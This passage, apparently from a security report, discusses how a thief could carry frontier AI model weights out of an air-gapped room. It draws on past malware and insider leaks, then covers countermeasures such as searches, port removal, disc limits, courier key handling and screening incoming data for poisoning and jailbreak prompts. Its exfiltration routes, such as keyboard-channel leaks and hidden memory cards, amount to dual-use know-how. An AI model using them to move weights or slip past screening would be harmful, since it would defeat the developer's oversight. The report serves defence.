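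The malware also has to start running on the isolated computer. More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious Windows shortcut files, or the "autorun" feature that starts a program when someone connects a drive. Some malware exploited a flaw in Windows to run without the user opening anything, while other malware needed the user to open a malicious document or installer. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcut files over a decade, but an isolated computer gets such a fix only when someone carries it in.

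About half the frameworks could only send data out, so their makers had to decide in advance which files to steal. The others could also receive commands through the drive, though most accepted only a few simple ones. Malware that can only send data out would probably be enough to steal model weights, because they are among the largest files on the network and easy to recognise.

Several frameworks were active for years before anyone exposed them. USBStealer, for example, dates back to 2005, but researchers first described it in 2014, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, but isolated computers don't send these reports.

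ESET classes the makers of all 17 frameworks as "advanced persistent threats", a term for skilled, patient groups that usually work for states. ESET could link some frameworks to known groups, but experts dispute or can only guess who made several others. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked CIA documents, and ESET had no samples to examine.

ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used sound, radio waves or any similar channel to cross an air gap. This suggests a developer should control storage devices before spending heavily on shielding, although a radio leak would leave less evidence than a drive.

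All the frameworks attacked Windows computers, and developers mostly train AI models on Linux, so these tools would fail on most AI servers. But attackers wrote them for the computers their victims used, and a state that wanted a model's weights could write new ones for Linux.

### The US military and Stuxnet

In 2008, someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop attached to the network of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. A worm called agent.btz (malware that copies itself from one computer to another) spread from there to other networks, both classified and unclassified. Guri says the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it.

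At the time, the military allowed staff to use the same drives on connected and isolated computers, which let the worm reach the isolated ones. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that analysts found the worm when it tried to contact its makers from inside the classified network. The air gap may have stopped those messages, but the US government has never said publicly whether the worm got any data out on a drive. In 2010, William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming it. ESET notes that experts disagree about whether the worm was created by Turla, a group that many researchers link to Russia.

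According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, operatives used a USB device to get the Stuxnet worm into a Windows computer, and the attack eventually destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, only after it had spread to computers outside the plant. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel were responsible.

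Stuxnet also collected information, but it could do its damage without sending anything out, as could malware that sabotaged an AI model.

### Infections reported since 2024

Attackers still use the same basic method. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that attacked an embassy's isolated systems with its own tools. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group stole data from isolated government systems at least three times. It is unclear who the group works for.

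*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean group's campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The campaign begins with malicious shortcut files, which were already common in the attacks ESET studied. According to *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems* (Paganini, 2026), the group controlled its malware through a commercial cloud storage service and used infected USB devices to reach isolated computers.

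A Japanese case shows how an infected drive can get past rules that should have stopped it. In June 2026, the newspaper Nikkei reported, citing leaked documents, that Japan's army had used infected USB drives for nearly a year. Nikkei described the drives as counterfeits linked to Chinese hacking operations, according to *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026). The drives reportedly arrived in March 2024, during earthquake relief work. CyberInsider adds that the incident affected more than 50 computers, including some used for classified command and control. Staff found the malware in February 2025 because one computer was running unusually slowly.

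*陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, summarises the findings the army published on 15 September 2026. A member of the force had brought in the infected USB drive, although the rules banned personal drives, and the headquarters then registered it as official equipment. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems separated from the internet, and skipped the virus check required at every use.

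The army described the malware as an old type that only copies itself. It said it had found no sign that the malware had spread to connected systems or that data had leaked. It could not establish where the drive came from, and it has not confirmed Nikkei's report of a Chinese link. Even if the malware did no harm, the infected drive stayed in use for about ten months. An AI developer that allowed only registered devices into an isolated room could make the same mistake by registering one without finding out where it came from.

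Malware of this kind is better suited to stealing documents than weights. A 64 GB drive carried between networks would need at least eight trips to take out the 500 GB version of a trillion-parameter model. The drive would be full each time, which its owner would probably notice. The malware on the connected computer would then have to upload the data, taking about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second. But if staff regularly carried out 2 TB drives with plenty of free space, malware could move the whole model in one trip.

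### People who walked out with secrets

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people who took material from the US Defense Department without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Public sources revealed the method in 45 cases. The table lists the methods and adds whether each could also get weights out of an isolated room.

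| Method | People | Could it work for weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hid the material in a bag, briefcase or other container | 17 | Yes, on a storage device |
| Hid the material on the body, such as under a hat or jacket | 7 | Yes, on a storage device |
| Sent it by email or fax | 10 | No, because the room has no outside connection |
| Memorised it | 10 | No, because the weights are too large |
| Misused a courier card, which lets staff carry classified material | 4 | Yes, if couriers carry drives |

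The numbers add up to 48, so some people presumably used more than one method. Jaros and colleagues later count 37 cases with a known method and do not explain the difference. By either count, most of these people carried the material out by hand.

They could do so partly because guards rarely searched them. In 1985, a government commission recommended that the Defense Department make all bags subject to search at its sites. The Department did not adopt the recommendation. Jaros and colleagues presume that it was impractical, since more than 25,000 people pass in and out of the Pentagon alone each day. An isolated room with 50 users would not have too many people to search.

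Brian Regan, whom the FBI arrested in 2001, carried out more than 20,000 pages in a gym bag over time. The FBI learned of his plan when an informant passed on letters in which Regan offered to sell secrets to Libya. At 3 KB of text per page, 20,000 pages hold only about 60 MB. But if a thief printed data as densely as possible, a trillion-parameter model compressed to 144 GB would fill roughly 33,000 sheets. That is not many more than Regan took, so guards should not ignore paper.

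Background checks at hiring would not have stopped most of the 83 people. At least 40 held a Secret clearance or higher when they started taking material. For 74, there was no evidence that they had chosen the job in order to steal. Twenty decided to steal partly because of a recent setback at work, such as a demotion.

Other people often had some warning. In 32 cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one of the 83 told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing. Even so, 11 continued for more than ten years.

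### Copying in bulk

Digital storage lets one person take far more than Regan could carry in a bag. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables and nearly half a million military reports from a classified network in 2009 and 2010. Manning told a court martial in 2013 that she did the copying mostly with rewritable CDs. She moved the military reports to a personal laptop and then to a memory card, which she took to the United States while on leave.

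The network had no connection to the internet, but its computers had working disc burners. Witnesses said that soldiers in the unit kept music and films on their work computers, so a disc did not look suspicious. The authorities found out after Manning described the copying in an online chat with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who reported it.

Edward Snowden copied documents from National Security Agency (NSA) networks while working as a contractor in Hawaii. In his 2019 memoir, he described taking files out on small memory cards. A 2016 review by the US House intelligence committee estimated that he copied about 1.5 million documents. Snowden has disputed the government's figures, and the number he copied may well be larger than the number he gave to journalists.

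Snowden's job as a systems administrator gave him a legitimate reason to move large numbers of files. Reuters reported in 2013 that the Hawaii site had not yet installed the NSA's newest leak-detection software. The agency learned how serious the loss was only after he had left the country and newspapers had started publishing. If the documents averaged 300 KB each, they would take up 450 GB, nearly as much as a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits.

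The 2016 theft of CIA hacking tools is probably the closest parallel to the theft of weights from a research network. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole the tools from the isolated network where staff developed them. The three frameworks that ESET knew only from leaked documents came from this theft. In 2017, an internal CIA task force estimated that the employee took between 180 GB and 34 TB. Even the lower figure is larger than the 144 GB compressed model.

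The task force found that the network had no effective controls on removable media. Users shared administrators' passwords and could see old data indefinitely, and the CIA did not monitor their activity. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022.

Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, allegedly took even more. Jaros and colleagues cite 50 TB, collected over two decades on paper and digitally, and kept in a house, a car and a shed. Some of it may not have been classified. They also quote a former employee who said Disneyland had more physical security checks. Investigators found Martin in 2016 while looking into another leak of NSA tools, and he later pleaded guilty to keeping secret material without permission.

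### AI and chip secrets

Recent prosecutions for stealing AI and chip secrets have mostly involved documents, which are much smaller than weights. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account. Google did not notice until December 2023.

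An air gap would have blocked the uploads, but other parts of the case apply to isolated rooms too. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though Ding was working there when Ding was in China. A guard who checks faces would prevent that, but an electronic entry log would record a false visit.

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people who had worked for the chipmaker TSMC with obtaining secrets about its most advanced manufacturing process. The engineers had reportedly used a phone to photograph documents on a computer screen. TSMC discovered this through routine monitoring of its systems. A ban on USB drives would not have prevented the theft, though a ban on phones might have if the files could be opened only at work.

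Whoever leaked the Meta and Mistral models did not need such methods, because the companies had already shared the weights with outsiders.

### How much fits on a memory card

Shops now sell 2 TB microSD cards that measure 15 by 11 by about 1 millimetre. When Manning was copying files, the largest microSD card held 32 GB. The 500 GB model would fill a quarter of a 2 TB card, or 715 rewritable CDs at about 700 MB each.

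The table compares the thefts with that model.

| Item | Amount of data | Compared with the 500 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Regan's 20,000 pages, as plain text | About 60 MB | 0.01% |
| Manning's diplomatic cables, according to press reports | 1.6 GB | 0.3% |
| CIA tools, low estimate | 180 GB | 36% |
| One 2 TB memory card | 2 TB | 4 copies |
| CIA tools, high estimate | 34 TB | 68 copies |
| Martin's collection, as alleged | 50 TB | 100 copies |

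Martin's 50 TB would now fit on 25 memory cards with a combined volume of about four cubic centimetres, less than a teaspoon. Copying the data takes longer than hiding the card. Many cards guarantee a writing speed of only 30 MB per second. At that speed, 500 GB would take about four and a half hours and the 144 GB version about 80 minutes. Colleagues or monitoring software could notice the copying, but someone who can leave a card connected overnight has enough time.

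### Thefts missing from the record

No one is publicly known to have taken model weights out of an isolated room. This is weak evidence that such rooms are safe, because no leading developer has publicly described keeping its main models in one. The evidence about storage devices therefore comes from isolated government networks, which often had thousands of users and weaker rules than RAND proposes.

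The known cases are also a biased sample. Jaros and colleagues included only people whom courts had convicted, so their study leaves out careful thieves and cases that the government kept secret. It also goes back to 1985, when most secrets were on paper, so it may understate how often a thief today would use a storage device. ESET could count only malware that someone had found and described.

Many of the thefts were discovered because the thief told someone or somebody published the material. A foreign government that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet. The CIA's task force wrote of its own loss that if the thief had given the tools to another state, and nobody had published them, the agency might still not know of the theft.

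## What stops a storage device from carrying weights out?

To carry weights out of an isolated room, a thief needs a storage device inside it, a way to connect the device, permission to write to it and a way past the guards. A developer can put a control at each point. The main official source of such controls is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a long catalogue from which US agencies and many companies choose. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 Standard as a set of additions to this catalogue. NIST's two-page guide *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) covers "operational technology" (OT), the computers that run factories, power stations and similar sites, where staff also carry files to and from isolated networks by hand.

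Neither publication gives figures on how often the controls work. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures each security level needs than about which ones reduce the risk most. Developers therefore have to use measurements from other settings, such as airports, or run their own tests.

### At the door

RAND's SL4 guidelines ban laptops, phones, USB sticks and other digital devices in and around the protected machines. Guests can never bring in a phone, but employees can get exceptions. Some exceptions are hard to refuse, such as those for hearing aids and insulin pumps. These may contain memory and a radio, so the security team would have to examine and record each one.

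Lockers outside the entrance are enough for honest people who forget they are carrying a phone. A dishonest person can hide a 2 TB memory card the size of a fingernail in a shoe, a seam or their mouth, and each kind of detector has trouble finding it:

- A walk-through metal detector responds to the amount of metal, and a memory card contains very little. If guards make the detector sensitive enough to notice the card, it will also respond to zips and dental fillings.
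- A body scanner of the kind airports use shows objects on the skin, but not inside the body.
- A non-linear junction detector sends out radio waves and picks up the distinctive echo that electronic components return, even when switched off. Security teams use it to find hidden microphones. It has to be very close to something as small as a memory card, and metal foil can block it.

Searches by people are also unreliable. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and those objects were far larger than a memory card. Guards at an isolated room have fewer people to search, though, and can spend longer on each one. The developer could also make everyone change into pocketless clothing it supplies, though many researchers would dislike this.

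RAND recommends hiring testers to attack physical security. The developer could have them try to smuggle cards out, but would need many attempts to estimate how often guards miss one. Even if guards caught the card in all 20 tests, they might still miss one in seven, because guards with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that guards miss fewer than one card in a hundred, the developer would need about 300 tests without a miss.

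A thief may not need to bring in a storage device, because the room is already full of them. Some server drives are the size of a stick of chewing gum and hold several terabytes. Someone who pulls one out of a machine doesn't need a USB port, and the drive may already contain the weights. Guards therefore have to search people on the way out, even if they searched them on the way in. Locking the racks and keeping researchers' terminals away from the machine hall also help.

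Guards also have to look for devices that stay in the room. At SL3, RAND wants a careful sweep for unauthorised devices about once a month. At SL5, it wants staff to inspect every machine on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, hidden electronics and swapped cables.

### At the port

When someone plugs in a USB device, the device reports its type (storage, keyboard, camera and so on), numbers for its maker and model, and usually a serial number. The operating system then accepts or rejects the device. The simplest control blocks any device that reports its type as storage. An allowlist is stricter and accepts only devices with approved numbers.

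Both methods rely on the device to identify itself truthfully. In 2014, researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that they could reprogram the control chip in some ordinary USB sticks to make the sticks act as keyboards. A thief could also program a device to report the identification numbers of an approved drive. Anyone with administrator rights can turn software blocks off.

Disabling the port in the computer's firmware, the software that runs before the operating system, is somewhat stronger. It also stops a thief from using a USB stick to start the computer in another operating system. But anyone with the firmware password can re-enable the port, and on many computers, anyone with time to open the case can do the same by resetting the firmware settings.

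The strongest option is to remove the port or make it unusable. NIST's rule on ports, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-41 Port And I/O Device Access*, allows organisations to disable them physically or through software, but describes physical removal as "the stronger action". NIST's methods include locks that fit inside the port, epoxy glue, cages and locked cabinets. RAND suggests removing or gluing up USB ports at SL4. At SL5, it no longer accepts software settings and wants the hardware removed or disabled. RAND considers disabling ports this way worthwhile even in a room with no forbidden devices, because it also hinders an intruder.

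A thief with a screwdriver can still open the case and use a connector on the circuit board. Locks and seals on the case slow this down and leave evidence for the weekly inspection.

Besides USB, NIST lists Thunderbolt and FireWire ports, which can let a device read the computer's memory directly unless the computer restricts it. Network sockets are another risk, because someone could plug in a tiny computer with a large drive. From SL3 upwards, RAND requires 802.1X, a protocol that checks each device's identity before letting it use the network.

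### Why a keyboard port is also a data port

A USB port that accepts a keyboard also accepts a drive, so removing every port except the one for the researchers' keyboard does not keep storage devices out. Someone could unplug the keyboard and connect a drive, or bring in a keyboard with a drive hidden inside.

Blocking storage devices does not solve this problem. A small device can pose as a keyboard and type commands much faster than a person, and one of the products RAND cites, the USB Rubber Ducky, does exactly that. Data can flow the other way as well, because the computer sends messages to the keyboard, for example to turn on the Caps Lock light. On a basic USB connection, a device of the same type as a keyboard can receive 64,000 bytes per second without ever identifying itself as storage. At that speed:

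500 GB ÷ 64,000 bytes per second ≈ 7.8 million seconds, or about 90 days

A thief who could run a program on the computer and leave a modified keyboard connected to it for three months could take a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter. A faster USB connection would make this much quicker.

A developer could use keyboards with the older PS/2 connector, which does not support storage devices. Malware sending data through it at full speed, roughly 11,000 bits per second, would need more than eleven years for the same theft. The developer could instead put a filter between the keyboard and the computer that passes only keystrokes, and only towards the computer. Secure switches sold for government desks work this way. In either case, someone should lock the cable in place and check that nobody has swapped the keyboard.

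### At the moment of writing

If results have to leave on storage devices, some computer must be able to write to them, and it is safest to allow this on only one or two machines. The US military moved in this direction after Chelsea Manning's disclosures. In March 2011, Pentagon officials told a Senate committee that they had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of the computers on the military's secret-level network. The exceptions were under strict controls, such as designated kiosks that required two people.

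The military kept those exceptions for operational reasons, mainly in deployed areas. A room with 50 researchers should need far fewer. A researcher could send a file over the internal network to a transfer station in a separate locked room. Two other staff members would check the approval and write the disc there, so nobody would both choose the files and handle blank discs.

RAND requires approval at SL5 for anything leaving the network, and from SL3 upwards for any full copy of the weights. Several people must approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and the developer must fix the number of copies in advance. As with the two-person rule, approval does little good if the approvers don't understand what is in the file.

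Encryption protects the data on a lost or stolen device, and NIST recommends buying drives with encryption hardware built in. These drives don't stop a dishonest employee who knows the password. It would be better for the transfer station to encrypt everything it writes so that only the intended recipient, and not the person carrying the disc, can decrypt it. An attacker who controls the transfer station could still encrypt the data with a different key, and nobody could tell from the disc, because properly encrypted data looks random whichever key is used.

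NIST also recommends an alert whenever someone inserts a device or transfers data, and a log of the user, the computer, the time and the device's serial number. An alert is useful only if someone acts on it quickly, because a fast external drive writes about 1 GB per second and can copy 500 GB in just over eight minutes. That is enough time for guards to stop the thief at the door if the alert goes directly to them.

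Logs help investigators after a theft, unless the thief is an administrator who can delete the entries. For SL4, RAND suggests sending logs through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, to a separate network where nobody can change them. RAND also suggests planting fake copies of the weights that raise an alarm when opened, but notes that many experts consider these ineffective.

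### What kind of device may leave

NIST wants organisations to buy their own storage devices and treat any others as untrusted. Each device gets a label, which may show who can use it, on which system and for what purpose. Staff keep the devices in a locked place, sign them out and return them. NIST forbids devices with no identifiable owner. It also suggests wiping new devices before first use, since a drive can come from the manufacturer with malware on it, though wiping may not remove malware from the drive's own control chip.

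RAND also recommends that any device used to take information out of an SL5 network be able to store at most a hundredth of the full weights. The device should be encrypted and easy to destroy, and RAND suggests that optical discs may be suitable.

The capacity this rule allows depends on how far a thief could compress the model. The table applies the rule to a trillion-parameter model. A CD holds about 0.7 GB and a single-layer DVD 4.7 GB.

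| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Largest device allowed | Disc that fits the rule | Discs needed for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 20 GB | DVD | 426 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5 GB | DVD | 107 |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.4 GB | CD | 206 |
| 0.1 (extrapolated) | 12.5 GB | 125 MB | No ordinary disc | – |

A Blu-ray disc holds 25 GB or more, which is too much to stop someone from carrying out this model's weights. A developer that follows RAND's advice to assume thieves can use a 4-bit copy would choose DVDs. One that takes the compression experiments seriously would choose CDs, which can still hold thousands of charts.

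The capacity rule limits how much data one lost or stolen disc can expose, and the monthly cap limits the total taken out each month. Without the monthly cap, someone could take out one approved DVD a day and remove the whole 4-bit model in under four months.

Discs have several other advantages over flash storage such as USB sticks and memory cards. They are 12 centimetres across, so they are harder to hide. Nobody can alter a write-once disc or add files to it after the transfer station has closed it. An ordinary shredder can destroy discs. Most importantly, a disc's type limits its capacity, whereas a USB stick has a chip that reports its own capacity. Fraudsters sell sticks that report more space than they have. A thief could do the opposite and bring a 2 TB stick labelled "4 GB".

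The disadvantage of discs is that the room needs a disc burner, and blank discs are cheap and look alike. Staff therefore have to number and count the blanks and keep the burner locked up.

### Afterwards: counting, wiping and repairs

Counting devices shows when one is missing, but not when someone has copied one. NIST's catalogue lets each organisation decide how to run its inventory. If a developer counts its discs once a month, a theft may go unnoticed for up to a month. A thief can also replace a stolen drive with one that looks identical, so staff should check serial numbers and seals too.

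Old devices have to be wiped or destroyed, and flash storage is difficult to wipe. Its control chip spreads data around and keeps spare areas that ordinary software cannot reach. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego tested a range of flash drives in 2011. One solid-state drive reported a successful erase while all its data was still there, and no software method for erasing a single file worked reliably. Those models are old, but the basic design of flash storage has not changed. NIST's 2025 guide recommends reformatting devices before reusing them elsewhere, but formatting alone often leaves most of the data in place, so it is not enough for a drive that has held weights.

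The catalogue has an optional rule that bans storage media that are hard to wipe, such as solid-state drives and USB storage. An AI developer could apply this rule to devices that leave the room, but hardly to the servers, because modern AI servers rely on solid-state drives. The developer would have to destroy those drives when it retires them. The US National Security Agency's standard for destroying solid-state storage requires reducing it to pieces of about 2 millimetres. A piece that size from a modern flash chip can hold several gigabytes, although reading it would be extraordinarily difficult.

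Another optional rule requires two qualified people to do the wiping, which NIST says guards against errors and "false claims" that it was done. A drive recorded as destroyed is ideal to steal because nobody will look for it.

Broken equipment creates a similar problem. If a site has 10,000 drives and 1% of them fail each year, about two break each week, and an 8 TB drive could hold sixteen copies of the 500 GB model. Staff may be unable to wipe a drive that no longer responds, but a specialist may be able to repair it and read the data. Many suppliers expect customers to return a failed part in exchange for a new one.

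NIST requires a named official to approve any equipment that leaves for repair, and staff to wipe it first. It also asks for records of who did the work, who escorted them and what they removed or replaced. The repairers' tools may also contain memory, so staff have to confirm that each tool holds none of the organisation's data, wipe or destroy it, keep it on site, or get a specific exemption to let it leave.

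The developer should never send back a drive that has held weights. It can buy a contract that lets it keep failed drives, or pay to replace them, which costs very little compared with training a model. It should also encrypt every drive from the first day and store the keys elsewhere. Staff can then make a drive unreadable by destroying its key, even if the drive is broken. This does not help if someone has already copied the key, so physically destroying the drive is still worthwhile.

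### When the weights are supposed to travel

The controls described so far assume that no legitimate device ever carries the weights. That assumption does not hold under the draft SL5 Standard, because couriers have to carry whatever is too large for a Weight Enclave's outbound limit. A developer with two enclaves may therefore regularly send out a drive containing the entire model.

Carrying weights out on the draft's encrypted drive conflicts with RAND's rules for SL5. RAND lets weights leave a completely isolated network only inside a proposed tamper-proof device that never outputs them. Nobody has built that device, so the encrypted drive is a practical substitute. It is weaker because anyone who gets both the drive and its key has the model.

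The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" during such transfers without specifying them. It has no section on protecting media and no rules for the drive's key or for the people who carry the drive. The full standard may fill these gaps, because Thiergart and colleagues plan to build it on existing US government requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. But according to FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)*, none of its baselines includes the NIST rules that require a named custodian during transport, require two people to carry out wiping, or ban media that resist wiping, so the developer would have to add all three itself.

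Transfers could also be frequent. If two sites exchanged updates every day, as Thiergart and colleagues tentatively suggest for training, drives would make 730 journeys a year. With a one in 10,000 chance of losing a drive on each journey, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be:

1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰ ≈ 7%

The rate is only an illustration, but official couriers do lose things. In 2007, the UK's tax authority lost two discs in the post that held the personal details of 25 million people. The discs were password-protected but not encrypted. The following year, the Cabinet Office told government departments to avoid removable media for such data where possible and to encrypt any data they did put on it.

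With good handling of the key, a lost drive would be an inconvenience instead of a disaster. The procedure below combines rules from NIST, RAND and the draft SL5 Standard with some extra steps to keep the key and the drive apart:

1. Two people approve the transfer. At least one is at SenL-5, the highest level of vetting, and a senior executive approves the copy as well.
2. The AI chips encrypt the weights before passing them to the computer that writes the drive. The draft already calls for chips that encrypt data before the rest of the machine can see it, so the computer never handles readable weights.
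3. The key stays in a hardware key store at the sending enclave. The couriers never have it.
4. Two couriers take the drive in a locked container with numbered seals. One of them is the named custodian, and both sides sign a record whenever responsibility passes to someone else.
5. Staff at the other end check the serial number, the seals and a checksum, a short number calculated from the data that changes if the data does. They report the results to the sender.
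6. The sender then releases the key, encrypted so that only hardware in the receiving enclave can use it. If the drive is late or a seal is broken, the sender destroys the key instead.
7. After the receiving enclave has loaded the weights, two people destroy the drive and record that they did so.

The 32-byte key fits within any outbound limit. It could travel through the wider SL5 Network or with a different courier on another day. NIST allows outside companies to act as couriers, but a developer at SL5 should use its own vetted staff, since RAND bans third parties from any access to the weights.

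A thief can keep an encrypted drive for years, hoping that someone finds a way to break the encryption. A 256-bit key should withstand even the quantum computers that experts expect. Those computers would break some common methods of sending keys over a network, so a thief who had recorded the message could recover the key. Delivering the key by hand avoids this risk.

The procedure is weakest at the step where the key is made. If an attacker has tampered with the chips, the chips might produce a key that the attacker can predict. The attacker could then decrypt a copy of the drive even if every later step went as planned. Two dishonest employees could also succeed if one had access to the key and the other carried the drive. Developers should therefore keep those jobs separate and rotate the people who do them.

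### Each route and what can still go wrong

| Route | Main control | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A memory card hidden on a person | Search on the way out, perhaps with a change of clothes | The card is very small, and guards may miss it |
| A drive pulled out of a server | Locked racks, two-person rule and encrypted drives | Two people work together, or the thief also has the key |
| A drive plugged into a spare port | Physical removal of the port | Someone opens the case and uses an internal connector |
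| A device that poses as a keyboard | PS/2 connector or one-way filter, with regular inspections | Someone bypasses the filter or connector between inspections |
| An approved disc | Transfer station, two-person approval and low capacity | The approvers do not understand what is in the file |
| A USB stick with hidden capacity | Write-once discs instead of flash storage | Someone gets hold of blank discs and the burner |
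| A failed drive or a server sent for repair | Keys stored elsewhere, and destruction on site | The records show a drive as destroyed when someone has taken it |
| An authorised drive full of weights | The sender keeps the key until the drive arrives | Tampered hardware makes a weak key, or a courier works with someone who has the key |

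## How do code and data get in, and findings get out?

An isolated network still needs software, security fixes, datasets and new research code from outside, and its researchers need to take results out. The developer has to check incoming material for anything malicious and outgoing material for anything secret.

### Software packages and updates

A Python script for interpretability research may load dozens of packages, many of which load others. On an ordinary computer, an installation tool downloads them from a public index. On an isolated network, the tool gets them from a package mirror, a server inside the network that holds copies of public packages. Staff download new versions on a connected computer, check them and transfer them to the mirror. Mirroring only a short approved list makes sense because RAND's SL3 rules call for code that accesses the weights to use as little outside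 software as possible.

Staff can compare a package's checksum with the one its publisher posted. This catches tampering in transit, but it doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or has been hacked. RAND lists several such cases. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to the public Python index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version also got the malicious package, which sent files and keys from their computers over the internet. On an isolated network, the package could have read the same data but could not have sent it out.

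In 2024, a contributor to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, added a backdoor after spending about two years gaining the trust of its maintainers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it about five weeks after its release, because logins were taking half a second too long.

A mirror that held back every new version for two months would have kept out both. It would also have delayed security fixes past the 21 days that RAND's SL2 rules allow for installing them on production systems. Those rules also apply at every higher level. Staff could let fixes through faster, but attackers can hide malware in a fix. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which RAND also cites, hackers added malware to a company's genuine, signed updates, and nobody noticed for about nine months.

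### Staging and screening

Under the draft SL5 Standard, anything from outside first goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where automatic tools scan it. Data that passes can move inside, and the rest goes into quarantine. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to record which version of a detector screened each file, so that they can rescan it when the detector improves.

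The tools have to look for adversarial content as well as ordinary malware. Adversarial content is data designed to mislead an AI model, even if it does nothing to the computer. Examples include training text that plants a hidden behaviour, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and code written to trick a language model that is reviewing it. The draft requires screening for all of these in text, images, audio, video and code.

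Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection "an open research problem" and say the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. They still require staging, tell developers to fund detection research, and ask whether good enough detection is possible.

The draft is also inconsistent about how much people must check. Its overview keeps data in staging until both automatic detection and human review are complete, but its detailed rules require people to review only quarantined data, and sometimes only a sample of that. The second version is more realistic because, at 250 words per minute, one person would need about 25 working years to read a billion tokens. If the detector flagged 1% of the text, reading that part would take about three months. An attack that the detector misses will therefore usually get in without anyone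 reading it.

Good screening could also obstruct research. Someone studying why certain prompts defeat a model's safeguards has to bring those prompts in, and a working filter would block the prompts. The developer would need to make an exception for labelled test sets and keep those sets away from any model that does other work on the network.

Research code written outside also goes through staging, and it must be tested and signed before it can run in a Weight Enclave. RAND's isolated room doesn't require testing or signing, so staging may be the only check on a script someone brings in.

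### Data diodes and gateways

Once a file has passed, someone can carry it inside on a disc, or the developer can send it through a data diode. In a common design, a transmitter on one side shines light down an optical fibre to a receiver on the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no data can travel back, whatever software either computer is running.

Most network software waits for the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, so it won't work over a diode. The sender gets no confirmation, so it adds extra data that lets the receiver repair errors, or sends everything several times. If a file still arrives damaged, someone has to request it again by another route.

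A diode that lets data in but not out protects confidentiality very well. Malware inside the network can't use it to send out the weights, or even to report that it is running. An attacker outside can send commands in through the diode but can't get a reply back through it. A diode is also safer than a USB drive, because a drive that carries data in may later carry data out.

The diode doesn't stop malicious code from entering, because it transmits whatever the sender gives it. Once inside, the code could corrupt an experiment or delete checkpoints. It could also gather the weights to send out another way, such as on the next disc. The developer therefore needs the same screening with a diode as without one.

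A network with a diode is not air-gapped by the CNSS definition, because the diode is a physical connection and no person moves the data. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit external network connections to the SL5 Network but do not specify how screened data should get from staging into it.

Code has to enter an enclave, and answers have to leave it. Government networks often handle this with a cross-domain gateway, which connects two networks and passes only data that meets its rules. It may accept a single file format, check every field, and build a new file from the contents instead of forwarding the original. According to the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reprint, ordinary commercial products generally don't offer filtering this strong. Gateways work best on simple data that software can easily check, such as a table with fixed columns of numbers. Software can't reliably determine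 what an arbitrary Python script will do.

### What researchers need to take out

Researchers mostly need charts, tables of scores, samples of the model's text, their notes and their own code. Some also want larger artefacts computed from the weights or activations, such as probes, feature dictionaries and fine-tuned adapters.

At SL3, RAND wants people to examine a sample of outgoing data, and software to look for anomalies such as large amounts of unreadable output. At SL5, several people must approve anything that leaves. The draft SL5 Standard relies mainly on its hardware limit and adds monitoring for concealed data. No leading AI developer appears to have published how its staff review research results or how long this takes. The best evidence on both comes from secure data environments, where researchers study confidential health, tax and census records.

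### How secure data environments do it

Many of these environments follow the Five Safes framework, which OpenSAFELY's *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server* applies to English medical records. The framework covers whether the project is appropriate, the researchers are trustworthy, the data could identify anyone, the system is secure, and the results are safe to release. An isolated room has close equivalents for most of these criteria, but not for the one about data. A health service can remove names from its records before researchers see them, but interpretability researchers need the actual weights.

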